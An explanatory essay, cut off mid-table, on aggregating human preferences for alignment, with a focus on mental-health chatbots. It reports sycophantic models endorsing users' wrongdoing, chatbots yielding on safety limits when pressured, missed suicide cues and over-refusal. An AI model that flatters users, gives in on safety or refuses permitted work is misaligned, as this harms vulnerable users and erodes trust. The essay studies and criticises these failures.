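When several people rate the same response differently, the developer has to decide how to handle the disagreement before training starts. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested several rules for doing this. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five prompts, each with a chatbot's response, and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings.

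All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The responses came from a small model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to adopt a persona, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 responses. Their ratings differed in about 85% of cases, though this counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings.

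Some differences were associated with the raters' backgrounds. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity and 21% lower odds for stereotypical bias. Conservatives had about 28% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for sensitivity and 27% higher odds for emotional awareness. Black participants had 58% and 44% higher odds than white participants on the same two criteria. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness. Country made no significant difference on any criterion.

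These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. The researchers tested 70 such differences, and seven were significant, all with p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce about one result that strong, so most of the seven are probably real.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on the toxicity ratings with DPO, using a different rule for handling disagreement each time. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows what each rule does when three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, and how much toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

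| Rule | What the model trains on | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 2 and 5 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1, 2 or 5, chosen at random because of the tie | 0.158 |
| One rater only | Whatever that rater said | 0.146 |
| Full agreement only | Nothing, because the response is dropped | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging, which also reduces each response to a single label, did almost as well. With about three raters and five possible answers, a majority vote must often end in a tie, which may be why it did little better than picking one rater. Requiring full agreement discarded around 85% of the responses, so its poor result may be mostly due to a lack of data.

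The experiment also didn't test whether the trained models still reflected minority views. It used GPT-4o-mini to assess how toxic the replies were, and nobody asked the outvoted raters whether they preferred the new models. Two human experts checked 50 of the replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's assessments 85% of the time.

In another comparison, models trained on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. The five-point reduction was about 22% larger than the binary one. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the five-point answers, and the binary version left out everyone who had answered "neutral". People given only two options might answer differently.

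Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together cut toxicity by only 0.159 and didn't improve emotional awareness significantly more than training on toxicity alone. When the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each reply's reward with the average for a batch of replies, toxicity fell by just 0.020.

The same percentages may not hold for replies about depression, because the study covered one subject in two rich countries and its raters were ordinary panel members. But the results suggest that a developer with three or four ratings per reply should average them or keep them all, since voting discards information.

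### A model for each group

If groups want different things, a developer can train a separate model for each. This requires knowing which group each rater belongs to and collecting enough rankings from every group. Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was about as large. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's.

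These results show that a group's ratings affect the model, but not that liberal or white raters are better judges of emotion. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness, and its standard may simply be closer to those raters' standards.

Splitting raters by group also leaves most of the disagreement in place. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone building a chatbot for women would still have to choose between women who want different replies. The two survivors at the start of this section are both women, and their disagreement comes from how they got out.

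Using separate models also requires a way to match users to groups. The chatbot can ask people whether they have been psychotic or guess from how they write, and many people will dislike both. No single model will fit someone who belongs to two groups, or to one too small to get its own model.

It would be cheaper to prompt an existing reward model to judge replies as a particular group would. Elle (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Perspectives*, a study of seven open reward models. She compared their scores for the possible answers to 493 survey questions with the answers Americans had given. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but they tended to favour the same groups. On average, they most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal were among the groups they matched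 least. Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could correct these leanings. A small project that starts from a general reward model to reduce the data it needs may therefore begin with other people's preferences, and should check which groups the model favours.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Pooling preferences hurts small and unusual groups the most. Suppose 90% of the people who will read a reply belong to a group in which 20% prefer it to an alternative, and the other 10% belong to a group in which 90% prefer it. The pooled figure is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%. A reward model that predicts 27% is off by 7 percentage points for the large group and 63 for the small one.

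Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this into a theorem. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gap between what a group gets from a model trained on pooled data and what it would get from its own model is at least a constant times:

ε(1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how much its preferences differ from other groups'. The gap grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences differ more.

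In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices 67% and 70% of the time. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Their alternative has two stages. The first sorts people into groups without asking who they are:

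1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts her choices.
3. Each reward model trains on the choices of the raters in its group.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until people stop changing groups.

The second stage trains the language model. At each step, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward, switching groups whenever another becomes the worst off. The "max-min" in the name refers to maximising this minimum reward.

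In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, and the new method produced short, positive ones. In a larger test, the first stage put all 60 simulated raters in the right groups within four rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained with ordinary RLHF on data with a ten-to-one imbalance won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively.

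The larger test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The GPT-2 test was also easy in one respect, since a review can be both short and positive, whereas no reply can satisfy both people who want a reminder to delete the conversation and people who want it left out.

The reminder example also shows a weakness in the method. If the 80 survivors all choose one reply and the 20 all choose the other, the two groups' reward models will probably show equally large gaps in opposite directions. The language model then does best for whichever group is worse off by including the reminder about half the time. That gives the 20 as much influence as the 80, far more than they get from pooling, but it still doesn't reflect how much more they need the reminder, because their choices didn't record that.

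Groups' rewards are hard to compare because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding ten to all of one group's scores could make that group look permanently well off. Developers can avoid this by measuring each group's gain since training began. A harder problem is that the first stage may put careless raters and impostors in a group of their own. No model can satisfy people who ranked at random, so they could remain the worst off and take up most of the training. The method also needs several rankings from each person, since one or two give little evidence of which group that person belongs to.

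### Fairness penalties

A milder approach keeps a single reward model but penalises it for serving groups unequally. The developer labels each rater's group and trains the reward model to minimise:

average error + λ × (difference between the groups' errors)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on equality. At zero, this is ordinary training, except that the groups may count equally in the average.

The easiest way to make the groups' error rates equal may be to make the model less accurate for the group it predicts better. Suppose one reward model is wrong about 20% of one group's choices and 40% of the other's. Its average error is 30% and the difference is 20 points, so with λ at 1 its total is 50. A second model with error rates of 40% and 41% has a total of 41.5. The penalty favours the second model, although it is worse for both groups. Developers can guard against this by rejecting any model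 that raises the error rate for the group they meant to help.

The penalty may also respond to noise when groups are small. If only 20 people with psychosis took part, a few odd rankings may account for the apparent difference between the error for them and the error for everyone else.

### A model for each person

A group can be split until each person has their own model. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that did this for a service that collects surplus food and takes it to organisations that need it. People affected by the service's algorithm built models that voted on their behalf on where each donation should go. The fairest choice isn't always the most efficient one.

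The participants were three employees of the service, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. They compared pairs of organisations that might receive a donation, each described by a set of features, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Whenever a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients. The system then combined these rankings with the Borda count, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains.

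The researchers chose this voting rule deliberately, whereas a pooled reward model follows it by accident. Random errors in the individual models are unlikely to change the winner under this rule, while rules based on pairwise majorities can be more fragile. Each person can also look at their own model and object to it. The researchers weighted the groups' votes differently, based on the participants' own views, and gave the service's employees the largest share. Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved procedural fairness.

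This would be hard to copy for chatbot replies. A few features can describe a food bank, so a few dozen comparisons may be enough to model a person's priorities. Two replies to a message about suicide can differ in thousands of ways, so developers who want individual reward models usually have to share most of the model between people and learn only a small adjustment for each person. Even learning that adjustment takes more rankings than many ill people could manage, and a new user won't have provided any yet.

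Participants' views may also change after their models are fitted. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a study based partly on interviews with people who run such projects, describes a system for allocating resources in which many participants' priorities were very different by the end of the process. Someone might begin by wanting resources near their own home, then change their mind after hearing from others. Many of the interviewees welcomed this, but it means that a model fitted in the first week may cast votes that reflect views the participant no longer holds.

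*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises a more basic objection, using the example of algorithms that assign students to schools. It argues that ranking a fixed set of options is an insufficient and unequal way to give people a voice. Parents can rank every school in the city, but that won't create a good one near their home. In the same way, a vote among 200 individual models could be perfectly fair even if every available reply misses what a survivor needs.

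### Choosing whom to ask next

A project that can't afford enough rankings from everyone can still choose carefully whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses a language model to predict each person's choices and can pay to replace some of the predictions with real answers. Spending the money where it most improves the average could leave some people badly represented.

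The method first estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. Since nobody knows the real answers yet, it uses the average prediction of three other language models as a stand-in. If the first model gives a 90% chance that a woman will prefer reply A, and the other three also average 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. If the others average 50%, the error is 0.41, and asking her becomes more worthwhile.

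The method then multiplies this expected gain by two priorities. The approximate value of asking person *i* one more question is proportional to:

*s* × *w*<sub>i</sub> × (*U*<sub>i</sub> + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here *s* is the expected error and *w*<sub>i</sub> is a weight that the developer sets, for instance to favour people with a particular condition. *U*<sub>i</sub> measures how accurately the data currently represents the person, up to a maximum of 1. The setting ρ controls how much priority goes to people whom the data represents badly, with none at ρ = 1. At ρ = −5, which the researchers used in their main tests, a question to someone with *U* = 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as one to someone with *U* = 0.9. After each choice, the method updates that person's *U* and picks the next question.

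Ding and colleagues tested this on groups of invented people with synthetic preferences, giving double weight to a random tenth of the people. Models trained with real labels for only 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between models trained on AI predictions alone and models trained on the correct answer for every comparison.

The "welfare" that the method maximises is the accuracy of the training data, not anybody's wellbeing. A chatbot that predicts perfectly what a desperate person wants to hear may still harm them. The method's group weights can also conflict with its priority for the person whom the data represents worst. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently negative ρ makes the weights irrelevant because all the effort goes to that person.

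The method also depends on the language models making different mistakes. If all four assume that people with psychosis want a firm reminder of what is real, the estimated error will be small, and the developer will rarely ask anyone with psychosis. First asking everyone a few randomly chosen questions would help catch a shared mistake like this.

### Should lived experience count for more?

When people with lived experience are a small part of a pool of raters, a developer could give their rankings extra weight. Suppose 50 of a general chatbot's 1,000 raters have had depression. Counting each of their rankings 19 times would give them half the total influence.

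The arguments from knowledge and from consequences both support giving more weight to the 50 people who have had depression. They may know which replies would make a depressed reader give up on the conversation, while the other 950 are guessing. The 50 also have more to lose, and the reminder example shows how easily a majority with little at stake can outvote a minority with a lot at stake. Weighting everyone equally is also a choice, and it leaves decisions about depressed users almost entirely to people who have never been depressed.

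However, a large weight magnifies mistakes. With the weights above, the 1,000 raters are as informative as 190 equally weighted ones, and someone who falsely claims to have had depression counts 19 times. The weighting also strengthens the majority within the group. If 30 of the 50 like replies that ask questions and 20 can't bear them, the 30 gain more power over the 20 as well as over everyone else. The extra weight may also apply to the wrong questions. Having been depressed helps someone judge whether a reply is patronising, but not whether it is right about a drug interaction.

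Researchers also have to decide who sets the weights. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* mentions the option of weighting decisions by how much each person contributed. In a study of depression, that would favour people who were well enough to do the most work. Asking the raters themselves to set the weights, as Lee and colleagues did for the food donations, would be fairer, though each group may argue for its own importance.

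None of the experiments described here tested whether giving extra weight to people with lived experience produces a chatbot that serves them better. Ding and colleagues come closest, but they chose the favoured group at random. They also put more effort into recording that group's preferences accurately, rather than giving it extra votes, and counted every comparison equally in training. That seems a sensible place to start, because it corrects errors in the record of the group's preferences without letting the group overrule everyone else.

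Developers who use extra weight can limit it to the messages and criteria that the lived experience bears on. The 50 people who have had depression could count for more in judging whether a reply to a depressed person is cruel or patronising, but the same as anyone else in judging travel advice. For the most serious harms, developers may do better not to add up votes at all. If ten of the 50 say a reply would have pushed them closer to suicide, the developer should find out why before sending it to anyone, even if the other 40 ranked it first.

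## What happened when a therapy chatbot was trained from a survey of 335 people?

Beikzadeh and colleagues wanted a chatbot whose replies people in distress would like and clinicians would consider safe. Commonly used preference datasets mostly cover subjects such as programming and storytelling, and the researchers saw no reason to assume that a model trained on them would suit therapy. They surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder, used the answers to train a small language model, and published the results in February 2026.

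GPT-5, six clinicians and paid crowd workers all preferred the new model's replies to those of the model it started from. But the rankings used to train the new model came from GPT-5, which simulated 100 of the survey participants, rather than from the participants themselves.

### What the participants told the researchers

The participants were 124 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and 211 people from Prolific, all of whom had a mental health disorder in the past two years. They answered questions about their background, diagnoses, treatment and views on AI. They also ranked five criteria for good therapy, taken from earlier research on what patients value, and rated the importance of each out of 5. The criteria were empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, respect for the patient's autonomy, and support for self-motivated change (helping people find their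 own reasons to change).

Empathy came first for 62.7% of participants, but the average importance ratings of the five criteria ranged only from 4.16 to 4.35. Someone who thinks all five matter a great deal still has to put one first. If a developer turned the survey into weights, using first places would give empathy 63% of the total, while using the average ratings would give each criterion between 19% and 21%.

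Beikzadeh and colleagues made empathy the main criterion in training because so many people put it first. They also argued, based on the high ratings, that a therapy chatbot has to do well on all five criteria.

### From 335 people to 2,379 pairs

To save money, the researchers kept 150 of the 335 participants. They scored each person's survey for completeness and consistency, selected from the high scorers, and removed some people from large groups with similar demographics. They used 100 participants for training and 50 for testing. The other 185 affected the model only through the survey's totals.

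Each of the 150 became a persona. The paper's example, which uses invented values, is a Black man aged 35 to 44 who has moderate depression and anxiety and isn't in treatment. The profile lists his views on AI and his importance ratings, 4.5 for trust and autonomy and 4.0 for the rest. It doesn't describe anything that happened to him or anything someone said that helped him.

The messages came from mental health forums on Reddit. After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, the researchers had 2,379 for training and 600 for testing. The posts averaged about 183 characters, or roughly two sentences. Mistral 7B, a small open model, took the role of a therapist and wrote five replies to each training post.

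For each post, GPT-5 adopted 50 of the 100 training personas in turn and ranked the five replies on each criterion, producing 118,950 rankings per criterion. The researchers pooled the 50 rankings for each post with weights equivalent to a Borda count and kept only the best and worst replies, which left one pair per post, or 2,379 pairs per criterion.

Pooling removed most of the differences among the personas. The paper's title describes the psychotherapy as "personalized", but the finished chatbot receives no profile of the user.

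The researchers trained a separate reward model on the pairs for each criterion. They then trained several versions of Mistral, some with DPO on a single criterion and others with multi-objective DPO on two or more.

### Empathy against safety

The first experiment covered only empathy and safety. Seven models replied to the 600 test posts, and GPT-5 compared their replies in pairs, using the 50 test personas. The replies appeared in one order for half of the personas and in the reverse order for the other half. In each pair, the reply that most of the personas preferred won. The table gives each model's average win rate against the other six.

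| Model | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Multi-objective DPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| One combined loss for empathy and safety | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitating the replies ranked best for empathy | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o and untrained Mistral, on average | about 17% | about 37% |

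The last row can be worked out from the others, because every win for one model is a loss for another and the seven shares must average about 50%. A safety figure of 47.8% means that GPT-5 rated the model's reply safer than its opponent's slightly less than half of the time. It doesn't measure how many of the model's replies were unsafe, so the table can't show whether any of the seven models was safe.

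GPT-5 judged the Mistral model trained only for empathy to be safer than the untrained one. Adding safety to the training produced a larger gain in safety and a smaller gain in empathy. Beikzadeh and colleagues describe this on their project page as a trade-off in which training for empathy alone sacrifices safety, but in these figures the empathy-only model is less safe only than the model trained for both.

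GPT-5 judged untrained Mistral, a model with only seven billion parameters, to be significantly safer than GPT-4o, which is a reason to be cautious about the safety scores in general. Mistral may have been safer on short posts like these, but GPT-5 may also have been responding to some feature of the replies' style that has little to do with whether they would protect anyone.

### Adding the other criteria

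In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model on all five survey criteria plus safety. For comparison, they trained another on safety and the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, which concern how much is said and whether it is true, relevant and clear. GPT-5's personas now chose the reply they preferred overall. The survey model won 74.1% of its contests, the maxims model 56.9% and untrained Mistral 1.1%.

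Beikzadeh and colleagues conclude that criteria specific to therapy work better than general ones, but their test favoured that result. Each test persona came with importance ratings for empathy, autonomy and the other survey criteria, but none for Grice's maxims. So when GPT-5 compared the two models, its input included a list of the qualities that one of them was trained on.

The gain in safety mostly disappeared. The model trained on empathy and safety had beaten untrained Mistral on safety in 69.8% of direct contests. When safety was combined with four or five other criteria, the trained models won between 51.8% and 53.7% of safety contests, against 46.8% for untrained Mistral, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to training on more objectives at once. The 62.6% safety score in the paper's abstract is therefore for the model trained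 on two criteria, but clinicians later assessed the survey model, which was trained on six.

The researchers also ran two automatic checks for toxic language. One flagged three of the survey model's 600 replies and seven of untrained Mistral's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other gave the two models almost identical scores. Neither check addresses the main danger in therapy, since a chatbot can reply politely and still miss a hint of suicide.

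### Six clinicians and a crowd

The researchers paid six licensed clinicians $300 an hour to compare the survey model with untrained Mistral on 100 of the test posts. The clinicians saw the two replies side by side without knowing which model wrote which. For each post, they chose the better reply or called a tie on safety, the five survey criteria and overall preference.

The clinicians preferred the survey model on every measure. It won 85% of the time on empathy, according to the project page, and its margins were smaller for safety and overall preference. On overall preference, most clinicians agreed with GPT-5's choice of the survey model for 64 posts, an agreement rate of 70.3% excluding ties, according to the paper. The clinicians must therefore have preferred untrained Mistral for 27 posts and tied on nine.

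This is good evidence that clinicians preferred the new replies, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 is a good judge. GPT-5 picked the survey model for practically all of the 100 posts, and a judge that always picked it without reading anything would also have agreed with the clinicians 70.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore zero. The researchers report this, but point out that other measures are better suited to lopsided answers and that a single clinician agreed with the majority of the others only 65.5% of the time. On safety, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a single clinician.

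The six clinicians hardly agreed about individual posts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. This doesn't invalidate the survey model's lead, because six people can all favor one model overall while disagreeing about where it did well. But their verdict on any particular post is an unreliable reference, and matching it is a low standard for GPT-5 to meet.

Two larger Prolific studies in the paper's appendix produced similar results. In one, ten people judged each of 200 posts and preferred the survey model to untrained Mistral on all seven measures. In the other, 18 people judged each of 100 posts and preferred the survey model to the maxims model. This second result helps answer the doubt about GPT-5's personas, since the judges were real people whose tastes weren't defined by a list of therapy criteria. The paper describes both groups as crowd workers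 and doesn't say the researchers chose them for having been ill. It also doesn't report asking any of the original 335 people what they thought of the finished model.

### How much of the model came from the survey?

Beikzadeh and colleagues used personas because asking people to rank replies on this scale would have raised ethical and practical problems. Their concern is reasonable. If a person needed two minutes to rank five replies on one criterion, 118,950 rankings would take nearly 4,000 hours, much of it spent reading about other people's despair.

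However, the final dataset had only one pair per post. If each of the 335 participants had ranked the replies to about seven posts, nearly every training post would have had one ranking from someone who had been ill. Those rankings would have been noisier than a pool of 50 rankings, but they would have been the participants' own judgements of actual replies. The researchers could also have used some of them to check whether GPT-5 ranked replies as the people behind the personas did.

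The importance ratings were so similar that they gave GPT-5 little to distinguish one persona from another, so the rankings may reflect GPT-5's own preferences more than anyone's profile. A simple test would have been to have GPT-5 rank the same replies with no persona, or with the profiles shuffled, and see how often the best and worst replies changed. If they had stayed the same, the survey would have contributed little beyond the decision to put empathy first. None of the ten models in the study was trained on rankings made in either of these ways.

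Cutting the sample to 150 people probably did less damage. The average quality score was already 0.983 out of 1, so the filter can't have removed many people, though some of those it removed may have been too ill to finish. Balancing the sample made it more ethnically varied, but about 85% of the 150 were under 45. Using a different hundred personas would matter only if GPT-5 ranked replies differently for them.

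Safety is a more serious problem because it wasn't one of the criteria in the survey. The researchers added it because they consider it non-negotiable in mental health care, and they describe it as a requirement of clinical practice, whereas empathy is something patients want. It would therefore have made sense for clinicians to rank the replies for safety. Instead, GPT-5 ranked them while playing patients who had given no opinion on what makes a reply safe, so the safety reward model learned from neither patients nor clinicians.

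GPT-5 also supplied the training labels and then judged the results. The researchers kept the test personas and posts separate from the training ones, which prevents the model from memorising answers, but it could still learn GPT-5's preferences and score well with GPT-5 for that reason. The clinicians' comparison suggests that this happened to some extent, since the model won on nearly every post when GPT-5 judged and on 64 out of 100 when clinicians did.

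Other language models have also rated safety too favourably. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which sets out a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, compared an early AI judge with 15 clinicians. The AI judge rated the chatbot's behaviour "Best Practice" 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians rated it "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, and the AI judge never did.

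Beikzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one small model, a fairly small dataset, and English posts from Western settings, and that they judged single replies without measuring whether anybody got better. They call for clinical studies before anyone relies on the method. For now, they suggest using the model to train counsellors or to draft replies for a therapist to check. The 74.1% preference rate doesn't support their claim that about a quarter of the model's replies fall short of what patients want, because the rate only shows how often its replies were preferred to the alternatives, not whether they were good enough.

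### When people prefer the harmful reply

Even if all 335 participants had ranked every reply themselves, the chatbot might still have learned to do harm, because people sometimes prefer replies that are bad for them. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, is the best-studied example.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the experiments. In one, 804 people read a dilemma in which most Reddit readers thought the writer was in the wrong, followed by a reply that either took the writer's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing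 a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a more neutral chatbot.

After talking to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. People who read about somebody else's dilemma also rated the sycophantic reply higher, so asking raters to judge replies to a stranger wouldn't avoid the problem. A developer who trained on either group's preferences would get a more sycophantic chatbot.

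The conflicts were deliberately minor, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. They also did not select participants for being ill. Someone with severe depression who blames herself for everything may need to hear that she did nothing wrong, and a reply that says so may be both welcome and true. The risk is in training on a criterion like empathy that doesn't separate acknowledging a feeling from endorsing what the person plans to do about it. Beikzadeh and colleagues define empathy to include "validation", which could mean either.

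Chatbots also give in when people argue with them. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, following scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot refused something, they continued the conversation in two versions, one in which the teenager accepted the refusal and one in which the teenager argued. When the teenager argued, the chatbots failed to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and drug use 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and the failure rate rose for more than 80% of them. The teenagers were simulated and an AI judge scored the conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a real teenager who had argued for a reply would probably have ranked it first.

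Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and asking them to focus on safety cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. These instructions helped much more with some problems than with others. The rate of failures that encouraged emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

People can also rate a reply highly without wanting it to come from a chatbot. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists rated AI answers above those of human therapists, but 76% of the users said they would rather ask a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend chatbots even for general information. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports the views of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university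 clinic. Those who had used chatbots found them easy to understand but rated their trustworthiness lowest, and were split over whether the chatbots had made them feel emotionally understood.

An older study found higher ratings for humans than for a chatbot. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025), 89 patients put the same questions to their psychiatrists and to ChatGPT in October 2023. The psychiatrists' answers about the patients' disorders scored 4.67 out of 5, and ChatGPT's scored 3.66. Chatbots have improved much since then. The patients also knew who was answering and had a relationship with their psychiatrist, and a blind comparison of texts removes both influences.

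### What clinicians see in chatbots' replies

If patients' preferences can mislead, clinicians could check the replies. Clinicians notice, for example, how little chatbots ask. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave 17 therapists and several chatbots the same scripted messages from two imaginary clients. The therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average and the chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions and offered far more reassurance. The therapists thought the chatbots gave too much advice without finding out enough first, and the researchers concluded that the chatbots were unsafe in a crisis.

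Those chatbots date from May 2024, but the weakness hasn't gone away. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse, including some that involved no risk. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, but 79.9 for exploring a person's risk, which means asking about it and following up. The worst score for exploring risk was 22.1, though the best models did well on both measures.

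These results look much better than those in *SAFE-Teen*, probably because the two tests used different tasks. Mock and colleagues' teenagers were told to argue, withhold information and turn down help, and many of the criteria penalised a chatbot for missing something. Some of the researchers behind *K-Bench* work for the company Kivira Health, and one now works for OpenAI, whose models were among those tested.

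Ranking single replies may make this weakness worse. After reading a two-sentence post, a therapist would usually want to know more before giving advice. But a reply that is mainly a question can seem less helpful than one with sympathy and five suggestions, and raters who see only that reply can't tell what the question would have led to. They might rank it higher if they could read the next few messages.

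The bigger difficulty is that clinicians disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 replies from four chatbots on eight qualities. The psychiatrists first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, but their agreement on each quality was still between 0.087 and 0.295, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed slightly more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit disorder, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

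In interviews, the psychiatrists seemed to want different things. One mainly wanted replies not to hurt anybody. Another worried about replies so cold or generic that the person would close the chat and never try again. The third thought that a reply suited to one culture could be completely wrong for another, and wanted chatbots to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

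Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common these views are. The measure of agreement also falls when all the replies are about equally good, because raters have little difference to detect. But carelessness doesn't explain a gap as consistent as the one over boundaries. Averaging the scores would produce a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

Clinicians agree much more when the questions are specific. In *K-Bench*, six clinicians filled in a long checklist for 151 conversations, and any two of them gave the same answer to an item 89.4% of the time. They agreed least about the severity of suicide risk, at 65.7%. These percentages include some agreement by chance, but "Did the chatbot ask whether the person has a plan?" is still probably a better question for a clinician than "Which reply is safer?" An AI judge that Vowels and colleagues calibrated on the checklist matched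 the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, far better than VERA-MH's early judge did with broad ratings.

### Whom the developers ask

OpenAI already tests its models with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with a physician's rubric for grading a chatbot's reply. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to screen these conversations, had clinicians check the result, and found 610 about mental health. When they ran 20 models on this subset, the best were statistically tied, and two models showed a measurable tendency to refuse.

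A physician writing a rubric can specify that a reply should ask about suicidal thoughts, but is less likely to note that the usual way of asking makes people lie. Someone who has denied being suicidal to avoid a hospital admission would know this from experience. A good psychiatrist might know it too, but only if patients had told them afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also consulted people outside medicine, through OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec and the public vote behind *Collective Constitutional AI*. But people with any one serious condition are a small minority of the public, so the physicians' rubrics and the public's principles can both leave out how a reply reads to someone in the situation it addresses.

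### Safety as a weight or as a limit

Beikzadeh and colleagues write that safety must be a "hard constraint", but their method gives it a weight in the reward, so a large enough gain on another criterion can always outweigh a loss of safety. Building safety into the reward this way therefore doesn't ensure, as they say it does, that a model can't win people's approval by becoming less safe. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* treats constraint-based methods as a separate category for this sort of reason.

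With weights, training maximises *w*<sub>E</sub>*r*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>*r*<sub>S</sub>, where *r*<sub>E</sub> and *r*<sub>S</sub> are a reply's scores for empathy and safety. With a limit, it maximises *r*<sub>E</sub> among replies for which *r*<sub>S</sub> is at least some minimum *c*. Suppose someone hints at suicide and asks the chatbot not to make a fuss, and there are three possible replies:

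| Reply | Empathy | Safety | Equal weights | Safety limit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to drop the subject and offers warm sympathy | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | Rejected |
| Offers sympathy and asks whether the person is in danger | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Chosen |
| Gives a helpline number and ends the chat | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | Allowed |

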